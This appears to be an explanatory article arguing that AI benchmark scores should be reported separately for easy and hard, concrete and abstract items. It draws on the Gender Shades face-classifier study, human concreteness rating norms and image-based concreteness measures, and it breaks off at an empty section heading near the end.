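# Reporting benchmark results separately for easy and hard, concrete and abstract items

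## What a benchmark score averages over

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases for measuring and comparing AI systems. Its result is usually made public as one number, such as 80% correct, which is an average over hundreds or thousands of cases that may have little in common. Researchers can instead publish separate scores for different kinds of case, such as easy and hard questions, or image captions about dogs and image captions about beauty. The contrast between dogs and beauty comes from research on multimodal systems, which handle images and text together. Researchers found that these systems tend to do better on concrete words, which refer directly to something a person can perceive, than on abstract ones.

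Some of the vocabulary comes from educational testing. An *item* is a single test case, such as a question, an image with its caption, or a pair of words. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) treats the language model as the test taker, each question as an item, and the score of the model's answer as the response. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe the usual routine in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. Developers train a system, run it on the items and score it on each one. The score is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though it can also measure speed or the quality of an output. The developers then combine the per-item scores into an *aggregate score*. A common version, according to *New Report* (February 2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, is the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark's items.

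An *item property* is any measurable feature of an item, such as its subject, its length, the concreteness of its words, or the minutes a person needs to solve it. *Disaggregation* means reporting results for groups of items, or along a scale, instead of only the average. In a loose sense, this is already common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 363 that give scores for some subset of the task and 91 that do not. But a subset can be anything, and it matters a good deal whether evaluators could have defined the groups before seeing any model's results. A property is *fixed in advance* if they can determine it without the results of the models under test.

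### The weighted average

Suppose that every item belongs to exactly one group. The number of correct answers in a group is the number of items there times the model's accuracy on them. Adding these products up and dividing by the total number of items gives

aggregate score = sum over all groups of (the group's share of the items) × (the accuracy in the group).

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write the overall score as μ = Σ wᵢ Ψ(f; Aᵢ), where f is the model, Aᵢ is a group of items, wᵢ is the group's share of all items and Ψ is the model's performance on the group. This equation holds for any model, any division of the items, whether or not the groups are meaningful, and any per-item score that evaluators average.

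The accuracies in the formula depend on both the model and the items, while the shares depend only on the benchmark. Benchmark builders often don't choose the shares with much care. Burnell and colleagues point out that a common way to build a test set is to gather a large dataset and split off a random part of it. The shares are then whatever the dataset happened to contain.

An invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 800 of them concrete and 200 abstract, shows what can follow.

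| | Concrete items (800) | Abstract items (200) | Aggregate score | Score with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 80.0% | 65% |
| Model B | 82% | 70% | 79.6% | 76% |

Model A answers 720 concrete and 80 abstract items correctly, for a total of 800. Model B answers 656 and 140 correctly, for a total of 796. A therefore leads by four items, or 0.4 percentage points. Such a small margin is realistic. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) notes that leaderboards, which publicly rank models by score, often separate models by less than one point.

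A scores 80% overall but fails three in five abstract items, which the overall score doesn't show. Abstract items make up a fifth of the benchmark and account for 120 of A's 200 errors. This weakness doesn't depend on a comparison with B, which scores 30 points higher on abstract items.

The ranking also depends on the mix of items. With equal shares of concrete and abstract items, B wins by 76% to 65%, although neither model has changed. A smaller shift would also put B ahead. If p is the abstract share, A scores 90 − 50p and B scores 82 − 12p, so their scores are equal at p = 8/38, or about 21%. B would lead if the benchmark had 211 abstract items instead of 200.

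An average can hide a weak group even when the ranking of two models is not in doubt. Suppose Model C scores 85% on concrete items and 35% on abstract ones. Its aggregate score of 75% hides a weak group, as A's does, but C scores lower than A on both kinds of item, so it ranks below A under any mix. The order of two models can depend on the mix only if each scores higher than the other on one kind of item.

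The example is not a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes as one model being better in every case and worse overall. When two models take the same test, the share of items in each group is the same for both, so a model that leads in every group also leads overall. The paradox can easily occur when the tests differ. A model with 92% on concrete and 72% on abstract items averages 82% on a half-abstract benchmark, while a weaker model with 90% and 70% averages 86% on the benchmark with 800 concrete and 200 abstract items.

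The mix of subjects in a benchmark may also affect comparisons between languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that more than half of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge across academic subjects, concern the humanities and social sciences. In its Korean counterpart, 76.1% of the questions are about science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If a model scores lower in Korean, the reason may be the language or the subjects.

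### How much the mix matters in practice

The same work gives an idea of how often real rankings depend on a benchmark's composition. Its team labelled 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks by subject, required skill and cultural focus, then tested 15 models on a selection of them. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sports. Among pairs with nearly equal aggregate scores in English, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points on the average subject. When the team assembled 1,000-item English test sets in four ways, a model's score varied by 3.39 points on average.

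Some of those swaps are surely noise, since two nearly tied models can rank in a different order on any two samples of questions. The questions are also mostly grouped by subject, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of concreteness. Still, a shift of three points is several times the margin between A and B.

Some benchmark scores depend more than others on which items are included. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how evenly 36 models performed across the parts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed some of the items that were too similar to one another. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks where performance had been even, but it often changed by a statistically significant amount where performance had been uneven, as on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. An aggregate score can therefore be a fair summary, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether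 it is.

An average can also stay nearly the same while scores on individual items change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) looks at an experiment in which researchers padded benchmark items with irrelevant text. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average was under 0.7 percentage points, while the median change per item, ignoring direction, was almost 7. Some items became easier for the models and others harder, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Because the 32 combinations share items and related models, these figures describe one dataset and not a general rate.

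Equal shares are not necessarily the correct ones, because the right shares depend on the use. A tool that labels photographs for a furniture shop will handle few abstract words, so even the 800/200 mix may have too many abstract items for its buyers' purposes. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Most readers of a score care about something like the wider population, so the shares matter a lot to them.

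Any average over different kinds of items involves a choice of weights, even if it looks neutral. The BIG-bench leaderboard averages over 200 language tasks, so a task about understanding sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning, as Burnell and colleagues observe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines the average scores of many benchmarks in one statistical model, acknowledges a related problem, that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Publishing two group scores creates this problem only if someone then includes both in another average.

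### The face classifiers

The best-known real example is software that classifies faces as male or female. As Burnell and colleagues summarize it, one such system appeared highly competent, with 90% accuracy overall, but a breakdown of its results showed that it misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men only 0.8% of the time.

The figures come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial classifiers in spring 2017 on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The system with 90% accuracy was Face++, from a Chinese computer-vision company. IBM's and Microsoft's classifiers also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 34.7% and 20.8%.

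The error rates depended heavily on how the two researchers grouped the faces. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces when they split the results by skin type alone, and 21.3% on women when they split by gender alone. The 34.5% error rate on darker-skinned women appeared only when they combined the two. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, with 0.7% errors, so the split by skin type averaged its best group with its worst. A score reported for one group is still an average over any smaller groups within it.

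The mix of faces also affected the overall score. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new test set but only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, an older US government benchmark. Weighting the Face++ group figures by each group's share of the new set gives about 90.7%. This is close to the 90.0% that Buolamwini and Gebru report, but not identical, because their error measure, one minus the positive predictive value, does not recombine exactly. Weighting the same figures by the IJB-A shares gives about 96.7%. The six-point difference comes only from the mix, since the classifier's errors within each group are held the same. An actual test on IJB-A would give a different result because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting.

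### Who is affected, and what makes an item hard

The face study is an example of "disaggregated evaluation", the term that *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses for assessing and reporting performance separately for groups of people. In the paper's minimal example, a system gets all 90 data points from one group right and all 10 from another group wrong. Its aggregate accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy for the second group is zero.

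Splitting scores by concreteness uses the same arithmetic as splitting them by groups of people, but for a different purpose. If a system fails one group more often than another, the gap matters whatever its cause, because those people bear the errors. Failures on abstract captions need not leave any particular group worse off, but the gap between abstract and concrete captions helps show what the system can do and where it is likely to fail next. Burnell and colleagues cite an example from spatial reasoning, where systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about "top" and "bottom".

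Barocas and colleagues report that evaluators of face recognition have split results since the early 2000s by the pose and lighting in the photograph and by the race, gender and age of the person in it. Pose and lighting help explain why a photograph is hard.

Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so photographs of darker-skinned people may be of lower quality. Buolamwini and Gebru checked for this by analyzing the South African photographs separately, since these had the most consistent pose and lighting and included many people of both skin types. On these photographs, Face++ had an error rate of 36.0% for darker-skinned women and made no errors for lighter-skinned people. They concluded that differences in image quality between countries could not fully explain the gap.

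### The proposal of 2018

Concreteness, like pose and lighting, is a property of the item. The suggestion to report results by concreteness goes back to Hessel, Mimno and Lee (2018), in *Quantifying the visual concreteness of words and topics in multimodal datasets*. They studied cross-modal retrieval, the task of finding the image that belongs to a text, or the reverse. They scored each word by how similar its accompanying images are to one another. Images that go with "dogs" mostly show dogs, while those that go with "beautiful" may show flowers, sunsets or weddings. Across 320 combinations of datasets and methods, more concrete material was easier to retrieve.

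Computing the score requires only the images and their texts, so concreteness is fixed before anyone trains a retrieval system or looks at its mistakes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, by contrast, mostly form their groups from a model's own predictions, so each model gets its own division of the benchmark.

Hessel and colleagues suggested that, because concreteness predicts performance before training, evaluators could report results "over concrete and abstract instances separately" instead of merging them into one metric. They made this proposal in a few lines, in a closing list of future directions. Their paper plots performance against concreteness, but its tables compare the methods by overall retrieval rate. They also wrote that an algorithm that did consistently well on non-concrete concepts would be a significant advance, even if it did somewhat worse on concrete ones. Model B fits that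 description, but it ranks second on the benchmark of 800 concrete and 200 abstract items.

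## How people rate the concreteness of words

Hessel and colleagues computed concreteness from images. An older method is to ask people to rate words on a numerical scale, without showing them pictures. Psychologists have collected such ratings since the 1960s, mainly for research on memory and reading, and AI researchers now use them too. A benchmark split based on these ratings is fixed in advance.

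Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) published the most prominent collection of English concreteness ratings in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. Raters scored each word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). According to the instructions, a concrete word is easiest to explain by pointing to something or demonstrating it. A person can explain "couch" by pointing to a couch and "jump" by jumping, but needs other words to explain "justice".

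### Four properties that are easy to confuse with concreteness

The property most closely related to concreteness is *imageability*, which is how easily a word evokes a mental image or another sensory experience. Dellantonio, Mulatti and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring inconsistencies can lead you forward*, found a correlation of 0.835 between the two across 4,260 words. The ratings differ most clearly for emotion words, which averaged 314 for concreteness but 433 for imageability on a scale from 100 to 700. Technical terms had no such gap. For example, "happiness" and "axiom" are both abstract, but happiness is much easier to imagine.

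*Frequency* is how often a word occurs in text. "Table" and "thimble" both name physical objects, but people write about tables far more often. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2023) found no correlation between frequency and concreteness among 5,448 English nouns, though it excluded the rarest ones.

*Specificity* is how narrow a category is. "Dining table" is more specific than "table", but the two seem equally concrete, as Löhr (2021) notes in *What Are Abstract Concepts?*. Words that share a part of speech can also differ in concreteness. Brysbaert and colleagues' raters gave the verbs "pour" and "evaluate" average ratings of 4.14 and 1.85.

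### The main collections

Brysbaert and colleagues recruited US residents in early 2013 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants earned 75 cents for rating a list of 300 words plus extra words that appeared on every list. Ten of these came first, to show the range from "infinity" to "sugar", and another 29 were there to catch people who ignored the instructions. In 149 cases, a participant appeared to have used the scale backwards, so the researchers reversed the ratings. The final collection has 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions, such as "zebra crossing", with about 25 raters for each. It includes only entries that at least 85% of raters knew.

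The new average ratings correlated at 0.919 with those in an older collection, the MRC database, across 3,935 shared words. The two sets of averages agree strongly, but individual raters may still disagree about a particular word.

Raters also relied mostly on sight and touch, although the instructions mentioned all five senses and physical actions. "Deafening" got only 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69. Connell and Lynott (2012) had already criticized the instructions for the older ratings, which described concrete words as referring to "objects, materials, or persons" but abstract words as referring to things beyond the senses. Those raters may therefore have applied different criteria at the two ends of the scale. A bias towards sight may be useful for image captions, since a photograph can't show noise directly. But the ratings don't measure visibility. "Atom" has a fairly high rating of 3.34, and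 Löhr points out that nobody learns what the word means just by having atoms pointed out to them.

Two other collections use scales from 1 to 7. The University of South Florida norms are mainly a record of word associations, but they also include concreteness ratings. More than 6,000 participants responded to 5,019 cue words with the first related word that came to mind (Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber, *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*). The 2004 norms by Clark and Paivio extend a 1968 set of ratings for 925 nouns. They cover many features of each word, including imagery, but far fewer words than Brysbaert and colleagues do.

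### Why concrete words are easier for people

In many experiments, people remember concrete words better than abstract ones and think of associations for them more easily. Psychologists have two main explanations. According to Allan Paivio's *dual coding* theory, the mind has one system for language and another for images and other sensory material. A concrete word activates both, while an abstract word activates mainly the verbal one. In the *context availability* theory, which Paula Schwanenflugel and colleagues developed, people understand a word by recalling situations in which it applies. When the word appears alone, this is easier for "ball" than for "impossible".

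Both theories are about people, but each suggests what images might do for a model. By analogy with dual coding, a model trained only on text has only the verbal code. Images should add a second code for words that refer to something visible, so concrete words should gain most. If context availability is the right analogy, abstract words are hard because they lack context, and longer surrounding text should narrow the gap with concrete words. An image could also supply context. A photograph of a courtroom might help with "justice", even though it doesn't show justice.

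The best way to test dual coding against context availability would be to vary how much context an abstract word has. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports that concrete items gain more from training on images, which fits dual coding but doesn't exclude context availability. The paper also uses context availability to predict that a language model should spread its attention over more of the surrounding words when it processes an abstract word.

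The effect in humans is less uniform than these theories suggest. Connell and Lynott (2012) list studies in which people processed abstract words as quickly as concrete ones, and cite a large analysis in which abstract words had the advantage once the researchers controlled for many other variables.

### What an average of 3 means

A word's average rating is 3 if every rater chooses 3, or if half choose 1 and half choose 5. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings spread around their average, is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, checked 14,592 nouns from Brysbaert and colleagues' collection. Only a handful of those with averages near 3 had a standard deviation even slightly below 1. Most of these averages therefore reflect disagreement, and few raters judged the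 words to be half concrete. Pollock also doubts that a rating of 3 has a clear meaning, since it is hard to say what half-seeing something would be.

Knupleš and colleagues went back to the individual ratings. Three of their nouns have almost the same average but quite different distributions:

| Word | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| definition | 32% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 32% | 3.00 |
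| discussion | 15% | 7% | 48% | 15% | 15% | 3.08 |
| hour | 23% | 7% | 23% | 30% | 17% | 3.11 |

Raters disagreed about how concrete "definition" is, while nearly half of them put "discussion" in the middle of the scale. The team used an algorithm to sort 500 mid-scale nouns into three groups by how their ratings were distributed, and the two words ended up in different groups. The team chose the number of groups, but the groups were clearly distinct.

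Still, mid-scale nouns do seem to differ from both extremes, though they are closer to the abstract end. Knupleš and colleagues also trained a classifier on other features of the nouns, such as how strongly people experience them through each sense and how varied their associations are. It could tell mid-scale nouns from the most concrete ones with 93% accuracy and from the most abstract ones with 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The team advises leaving mid-scale nouns out or treating them according to how raters disagree.

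The problem matters most when researchers divide words at a single cut-off. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) call words rated below 3 on average abstract and all others concrete, which gives them 954 abstract and 1,128 concrete words. With 25 ratings per word, one rater changing a 5 to a 1 lowers the average by 0.16, which would be enough to move any of the three words in the table from concrete to abstract. In *A new statistical model for analyzing rating scale data*, Munoz-Rubke, Kafadar and James (2017) warn that outliers can distort averages and that averages can suggest differences between words where there may be none.

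An "abstract" group can also consist largely of words whose concreteness raters dispute. Pollock examined the words used in 12 published experiments on concreteness. The ratings of the abstract words had an average standard deviation above 1 in all 12 experiments, while those of the concrete words averaged below 1 in 11. Pollock then ran three memory experiments using words that raters had agreed on. The first two found no advantage for concrete words, but the third, which had an additional control, did. So concrete words can still have an advantage when disputed words are excluded, but earlier experiments may have partly measured how people handle disputed words. A benchmark split at a rating of 3 has the same weakness, because a model's low score on the abstract half might be due to ambiguity.

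### Senses, metaphors, names and function words

Raters disagree partly because they see each word without a sentence. Pollock's example is "deed", which can mean a legal document or a heroic act. Löhr adds "bank", "school" and "chair", which can mean a piece of furniture or the head of a committee. "Table" scored 604 out of 700 in the MRC database, although it can also mean rows and columns of figures. A photograph often makes clear which sense of a word its caption uses, but the word's rating stays the same.

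Metaphor causes a similar problem. "Pour" gets the same rating, 4.14, in "pour the milk" and "pour scorn". In "spill the beans", the verb and the noun are both concrete, but the phrase means revealing a secret.

Brysbaert and colleagues left proper names out of their list, so names of people and cities have no rating, although they are common in captions. They also left out most inflected forms, so a researcher has to look up "runs" under "run". Some function words, which mainly have a grammatical role, are rated, but their ratings are hard to interpret. For example, "on" is rated 3.25, "their" 3.34 and "himself" 3.50, all well above "religion" at 1.71.

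### From word ratings to a score for an item

Benchmark items usually contain several words, so an evaluator has to combine their ratings. Roy and colleagues average over all the words in a question. An evaluator could also average only the content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) or take the lowest rating in the text. Suppose a photograph of dejected football supporters has the caption "Their gloom can stop". The four words have ratings of 3.34, 1.86, 4.55 and 3.68.

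| Rule | Calculation | Score | Group at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all words | (3.34 + 1.86 + 4.55 + 3.68) / 4 | 3.36 | concrete |
| Average of content words | (1.86 + 3.68) / 2 | 2.77 | abstract |
| Lowest rating | 1.86 | 1.86 | abstract |

The first rule classifies the caption as concrete mainly because of "can", whose rating of 4.55 makes sense for a tin can but not for the auxiliary verb. The choice of collection also matters. When the older MRC ratings are converted to the five-point scale, the four words average only 2.55. This is an extreme example, since all four are among the 40 words on which the two collections differ most. Most captions would be less sensitive to the choice of collection.

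Each rule has drawbacks. Averaging all the words gives a lot of weight to grammatical words, and in a long caption one important abstract word hardly affects the result. Using the lowest rating catches that word, but longer captions have more chances to include one, so the score partly measures length. Averaging only content words avoids the problem with "can" but doesn't help with ambiguous nouns or metaphors. No rule is clearly best for every benchmark, so evaluators should at least choose one before they see any model's results.

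Words without a rating need a rule too. Roy and colleagues give 5 to proper names that are missing from the list and 0 to missing function words, although the scale itself starts at 1. If a text has n words with an average of m, one more word with a score of s changes the average by

(s − m) / (n + 1).

Adding an unlisted name to the four-word caption raises its average from 3.36 to 3.69, while adding an unlisted function word lowers it to 2.69, making the caption abstract. Leaving the function word out of the average would keep the score at 3.36. Roy and colleagues group their questions in steps of 0.6, so the drop of 0.67 is more than one step. The effect is smaller in longer texts. In a 20-word question with an average of 3, adding an unlisted function word lowers the score by 0.14.

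Giving every unlisted name a 5 is also questionable, because "Brexit" would be rated as concrete as "Paris", and a question about an abstract dispute between several politicians could be rated very concrete because of their names.

### Newer ratings, from people and from models

Some newer collections fill these gaps. *Concreteness ratings for 62,000 English multiword expressions* (Muraki, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) lets an evaluator score many phrases as a whole instead of combining the ratings of their words. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2020), 3,500 people rated 39,707 concepts separately for six kinds of perception and five parts of the body used in action. For a benchmark with images, the vision rating alone may be more useful than general concreteness.

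Ratings also exist for other languages. Bonin, Méot and Bugaiska (2018) rated 1,659 French words, and they cite recent collections in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. Human ratings of words in context are much rarer.

Software can produce ratings for far more words than people can. In *English Abstractness / Concreteness Ratings*, Köper and Schulte im Walde used a neural network to score 3 million English words and expressions from word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on the contexts where each word occurs. The results include brand names. "Oreo cookies" scored 9.39 for concreteness, while "ideals" scored 0.08.

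Language models can also rate words directly. Jiang and colleagues asked eight of them to rate 2,082 words on the five-point scale and compared the answers with Brysbaert and colleagues' averages. They measured the root mean square error, a typical error size that gives large misses more weight. Without images, the lowest error was 0.745, for both Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and the highest was 1.377, for LLaVA 1.5. Even an error of 0.745 is large on a scale from 1 to 5, and could easily put a word with a human average of 3.5 into the abstract group. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

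Adding a picture often made the ratings of abstract words less accurate. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 a photograph retrieved for each word along with the word itself, its error on abstract words rose from 0.730 to 0.951, while its error on concrete words fell from 0.758 to 0.616. Matching photographs led to higher ratings than mismatched ones, which helps with concrete words and hurts with abstract ones. In a related test of imagery ratings, 50 people didn't show a comparable decline in accuracy. It is therefore probably safer not to give a model the images when it rates the words in their captions.

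Roy and colleagues had two Llama models rate each word in the context of a question. For each word, they compared the spread of the model's ratings with that of human ratings, using a measure of divergence that is zero when the two are identical. The average was 10.1 for the text-only model and 9.4 for the one trained on images. The image-trained model also agreed more closely with people on concrete words than on abstract ones, but this trend was not statistically reliable for the text-only model. However, the human raters had seen each word in isolation, so a model that correctly gave "can" a low rating as an auxiliary verb would seem to disagree with them.

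Model ratings could still be useful for names and phrases that people haven't rated, especially if human raters check a sample. The ratings should preferably come from a model that isn't being tested. If a tested model misinterprets a word, it may put the item in the wrong group and also answer it wrongly, which would distort the comparison between groups.

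## How concreteness is computed from the images in a dataset

*Visual concreteness* measures how similar the images that accompany a word in a particular dataset are to one another. A word's score can therefore differ between datasets, while its human rating stays the same. The score needs no raters, so it can cover names and any language, but it depends on the choice of images and on the software that compares them.

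### The average distance between images

Kiela, Hill and colleagues (2014) proposed an early measure of this kind in *Improving Multi-Modal Representations Using Image Dispersion*. Experiments had shown that images help a computer represent the meaning of words like "chocolate" but can make the representation worse for words like "guilt". The team wanted to separate the two kinds of words automatically and use images only for those like "chocolate".

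For each word, they downloaded the first 50 results from Google Images. Software then turned each image into a vector, a list of 50 numbers that counts how often certain small visual patterns occur in it. The *cosine distance* between two vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For lists of counts, it is 0 if the patterns occur in the same proportions and 1 if the images have no patterns in common. *Image dispersion* is the average distance over all pairs of images:

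d(w) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j,

where n is the number of images for the word w, and wᵢ is the vector of the i-th image. With 50 images there are 1,225 pairs. The printed formula has 1/(2n(n − 1)) in front of the sum, which would give only a quarter of the average. This is apparently a misprint, since the paper describes an average and reports scores of up to 1.

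Low dispersion suggests a concrete word. "Shirt" and "bed" had the lowest scores in one sample, at 0.488 and 0.495, while "ego" and "nonsense" had the highest, at 1.000 and 0.999.

To test the measure, Kiela and colleagues drew 100 words from the most concrete quarter of the South Florida norms and 100 from the most abstract quarter. They classified words with below-median dispersion as concrete and the rest as abstract, which was correct for 81% of the words. Since the median puts 100 words on each side, about 19 words of each kind were misclassified, a fairly high error rate for words from the two ends of the scale.

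In a second sample of 200 words, which covered the whole scale, dispersion had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with abstractness. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Dispersion was a weaker substitute for human ratings in another task, predicting whether an adjective modifies a noun literally. Earlier researchers had reached 79% accuracy with a classifier that used human concreteness ratings of the nouns. The same kind of classifier reached 63% with dispersion, and always guessing the more common answer would have given 55%.

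### Counting neighbours that share a word

The score of Hessel and colleagues uses the images of the dataset under study instead of search results. It also replaces the average distance with a count of nearest neighbours. They compute it as follows:

1. Turn every image in the dataset into a vector, using a neural network that has already learned to recognize objects.
2. For each image that has the word in its caption or tags, find the k images with the most similar vectors. The team used k = 50, and report stable results for 25 and 100.
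3. Count how many of these k neighbours also have the word.
4. Average the counts over all the word's images.
5. Divide by the count expected if the images were arranged at random, which is about k times the number of images with the word, divided by the number of all images.

In symbols, if V is the set of images with the word, n is the number of all images, and NN(v) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of image v, then

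concreteness = [average over v in V of |NN(v) ∩ V|] / (k|V| / n).

An invented dataset of 10,000 images shows how this works with k = 50.

| Word | Images with the word | Average number of neighbours that share it | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 200 | 20 | 50 × 200 / 10,000 = 1 | 20 |
| beautiful | 400 | 3 | 50 × 400 / 10,000 = 2 | 1.5 |

An image of a dog has 20 times as many neighbours with the word "dog" as it would in a random arrangement. For "beautiful", the ratio is only 1.5.

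Dividing by the count expected by chance matters most for very common words. Suppose that "and" appears in the captions of 9,000 of the 10,000 images. Even if these images have nothing in common, an average of 45 of each image's 50 neighbours will also have "and" in their captions. Without the division, "and" would seem more than twice as concrete as "dog". But the count expected by chance is also 45, so "and" scores 1.

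The correction doesn't make the score fully independent of frequency. An image can't share a word with more than k neighbours, so the highest possible score for a word with more than k images is n/|V|, which is 50 for "dog" but 25 for "beautiful". Rarer words can therefore score higher. Hessel and colleagues found that rarer words and topics tended to be more concrete, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.71 in their four datasets. This limit may explain some of that pattern, though rare words may also refer to more distinctive things.

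Counting neighbours works even when a word has more than one typical picture. Suppose that the 200 dog images form two groups of 100, such as close-ups and dogs on beaches, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between them. The average pairwise distance is then about 0.5, which makes "dog" look only moderately concrete. But all 50 nearest neighbours of every dog image are dog images, so the neighbour score is at its maximum. The same applies to a word with two visible senses, such as "bat".

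The method also needs a lot of images. Hessel and colleagues scored only words with at least 100 images, to keep the averages stable. In a benchmark with 1,000 images, a word would have to appear with at least one image in ten to qualify. An evaluator would usually have to compute the scores on a larger dataset, such as the training data, and then apply them to the benchmark's captions. Each score is for a single word, so the evaluator also needs a rule for combining word scores into a score for each caption.

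### Topics and margins of error

Long texts, such as encyclopedia articles, contain so many words that a single word is a weak clue to what the accompanying image shows. Hessel and colleagues therefore used topics instead of single words for these texts. A topic is a group of words that tend to occur together. A statistical model finds the topics and represents each text as a mix of them. For example, an article might be 70% about ice hockey and 30% about Canada.

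The score for topics replaces the count of shared neighbours with a weighted sum. If Yᵥ is the topic's share in the text of image v, then

concreteness = (n / k) × Σᵥ [Yᵥ × (sum of Yⱼ over the k nearest neighbours j of v)] / (Σᵥ Yᵥ)².

If all shares are 0 or 1, this formula gives the same score as the one for words. If every image has the same share of the topic, the score is 1, which is the chance level. Hessel and colleagues note on their project page that a later version of the paper corrects a typo in this formula, so that version is the one to use. Among 256 topics in Wikipedia articles, sports topics were often highly concrete and linguistics was the least concrete.

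Both scores are averages, so the researcher can compute confidence intervals for them, either by assuming a normal distribution or by *bootstrapping*, which means recomputing the score on many random resamples of the images. Suppose the number of shared neighbours for the 200 dog images has a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average is then 10/√200, or about 0.7, and the 95% interval for the score runs from about 18.6 to 21.4. This interval is probably a little too narrow, because images that are each other's neighbours don't give independent counts. It also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of network, which can be much larger.

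### Agreement with human ratings

Hessel and colleagues computed concreteness scores for four datasets. COCO has 123,000 photographs with five short captions each, and their Flickr collection has 754,000 user-tagged photographs. The other two contain 549,000 images from Wikipedia articles and 405,000 from historical books in the British Library. They compared the scores with ratings from the South Florida norms. To rate topics, they averaged the ratings of each topic's 100 most probable words.

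The scores correlated positively with the ratings in COCO, Flickr and Wikipedia, and more strongly than word or topic frequency did. Within Flickr, however, the scores of adjectives didn't correlate with the ratings. In the British Library books, neither the scores nor frequency correlated significantly with the ratings. The book data are noisy because the text came from automatic scans and each image was paired with all the words within a three-page window, many of which probably had nothing to do with it.

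Wu and Bruch (2025), in *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space*, retested the method on COCO against Brysbaert and colleagues' larger collection. The correlation was 0.45, but the method could score only about 1,000 of the rated words (2.7%). Wu and Bruch attribute this to the many rated words that never appear in the captions. However, their figures show that 28.7% do appear, so the main reason is probably that most of those have too few images.

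A correlation of 0.45 is hard to interpret. Some of the disagreement between the ratings and the score must be error, but some may reflect a real difference, because the raters judged what a word means in general and the score measures how one dataset uses it.

### Does concreteness belong to a word or to its use?

The same word often gets different concreteness scores in the two photograph collections. Hessel and colleagues scored 1,129 words in both COCO and Flickr, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.48. "London" was the 9th most concrete word in COCO but ranked 1,110th in Flickr. COCO's pictures of London tend to show Big Ben or double-decker buses, while Flickr users add "London" as a place tag to all sorts of photographs. "Watch" ranked 196th in Flickr, where it usually means the timepiece, and 958th in COCO, where it is usually a verb.

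Some scores depend more on which images are in the dataset than on what the word means. In COCO, "magnets" ranked 6th and "refrigerator" ranked 329th, although both are solid objects. The magnets were on a refrigerator in 150 of 151 cases, so their images looked alike, and the score for "magnets" seems to measure how similar refrigerator doors are. Refrigerators often appeared without magnets, in more varied kitchens.

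It seems best to treat the human rating and the dataset score as two different properties. The rating describes a word's usual meaning, and the score describes how consistently a dataset pairs the word with similar pictures. The score is useful for predicting which captions in one dataset will be hard for a model, because it reflects the pictures the model will be given. Human ratings are much better for comparing results across benchmarks, because they sort captions the same way in each one. With dataset scores, a caption about London could count as concrete in one benchmark and abstract in another, so the two "abstract" groups would contain different kinds of language.

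A word's dataset score is still an average over its uses. If a dataset contains images of both watches and people watching television, "watch" gets one score for both. In principle, an evaluator could score each occurrence of a word separately by counting shared neighbours for a single image. These scores could vary with context, like the ratings Roy and colleagues collected from language models, but each would be much noisier than an average over hundreds of images.

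Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Visual Attributes of Concrete and Abstract Concepts*, identify five common reasons why the images for a word vary. The word may have several senses. Its object may appear against different backgrounds, as bananas do on a tree and on a table. People may picture the same idea differently, as with "equality". The results may include images from popular culture, as when a search for "office" returns stills from the television series. Finally, some words, such as "intention", have no distinctive picture. Only the last reason is clearly related to abstractness, but all five can lower a word's concreteness score.

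### What "before training" means

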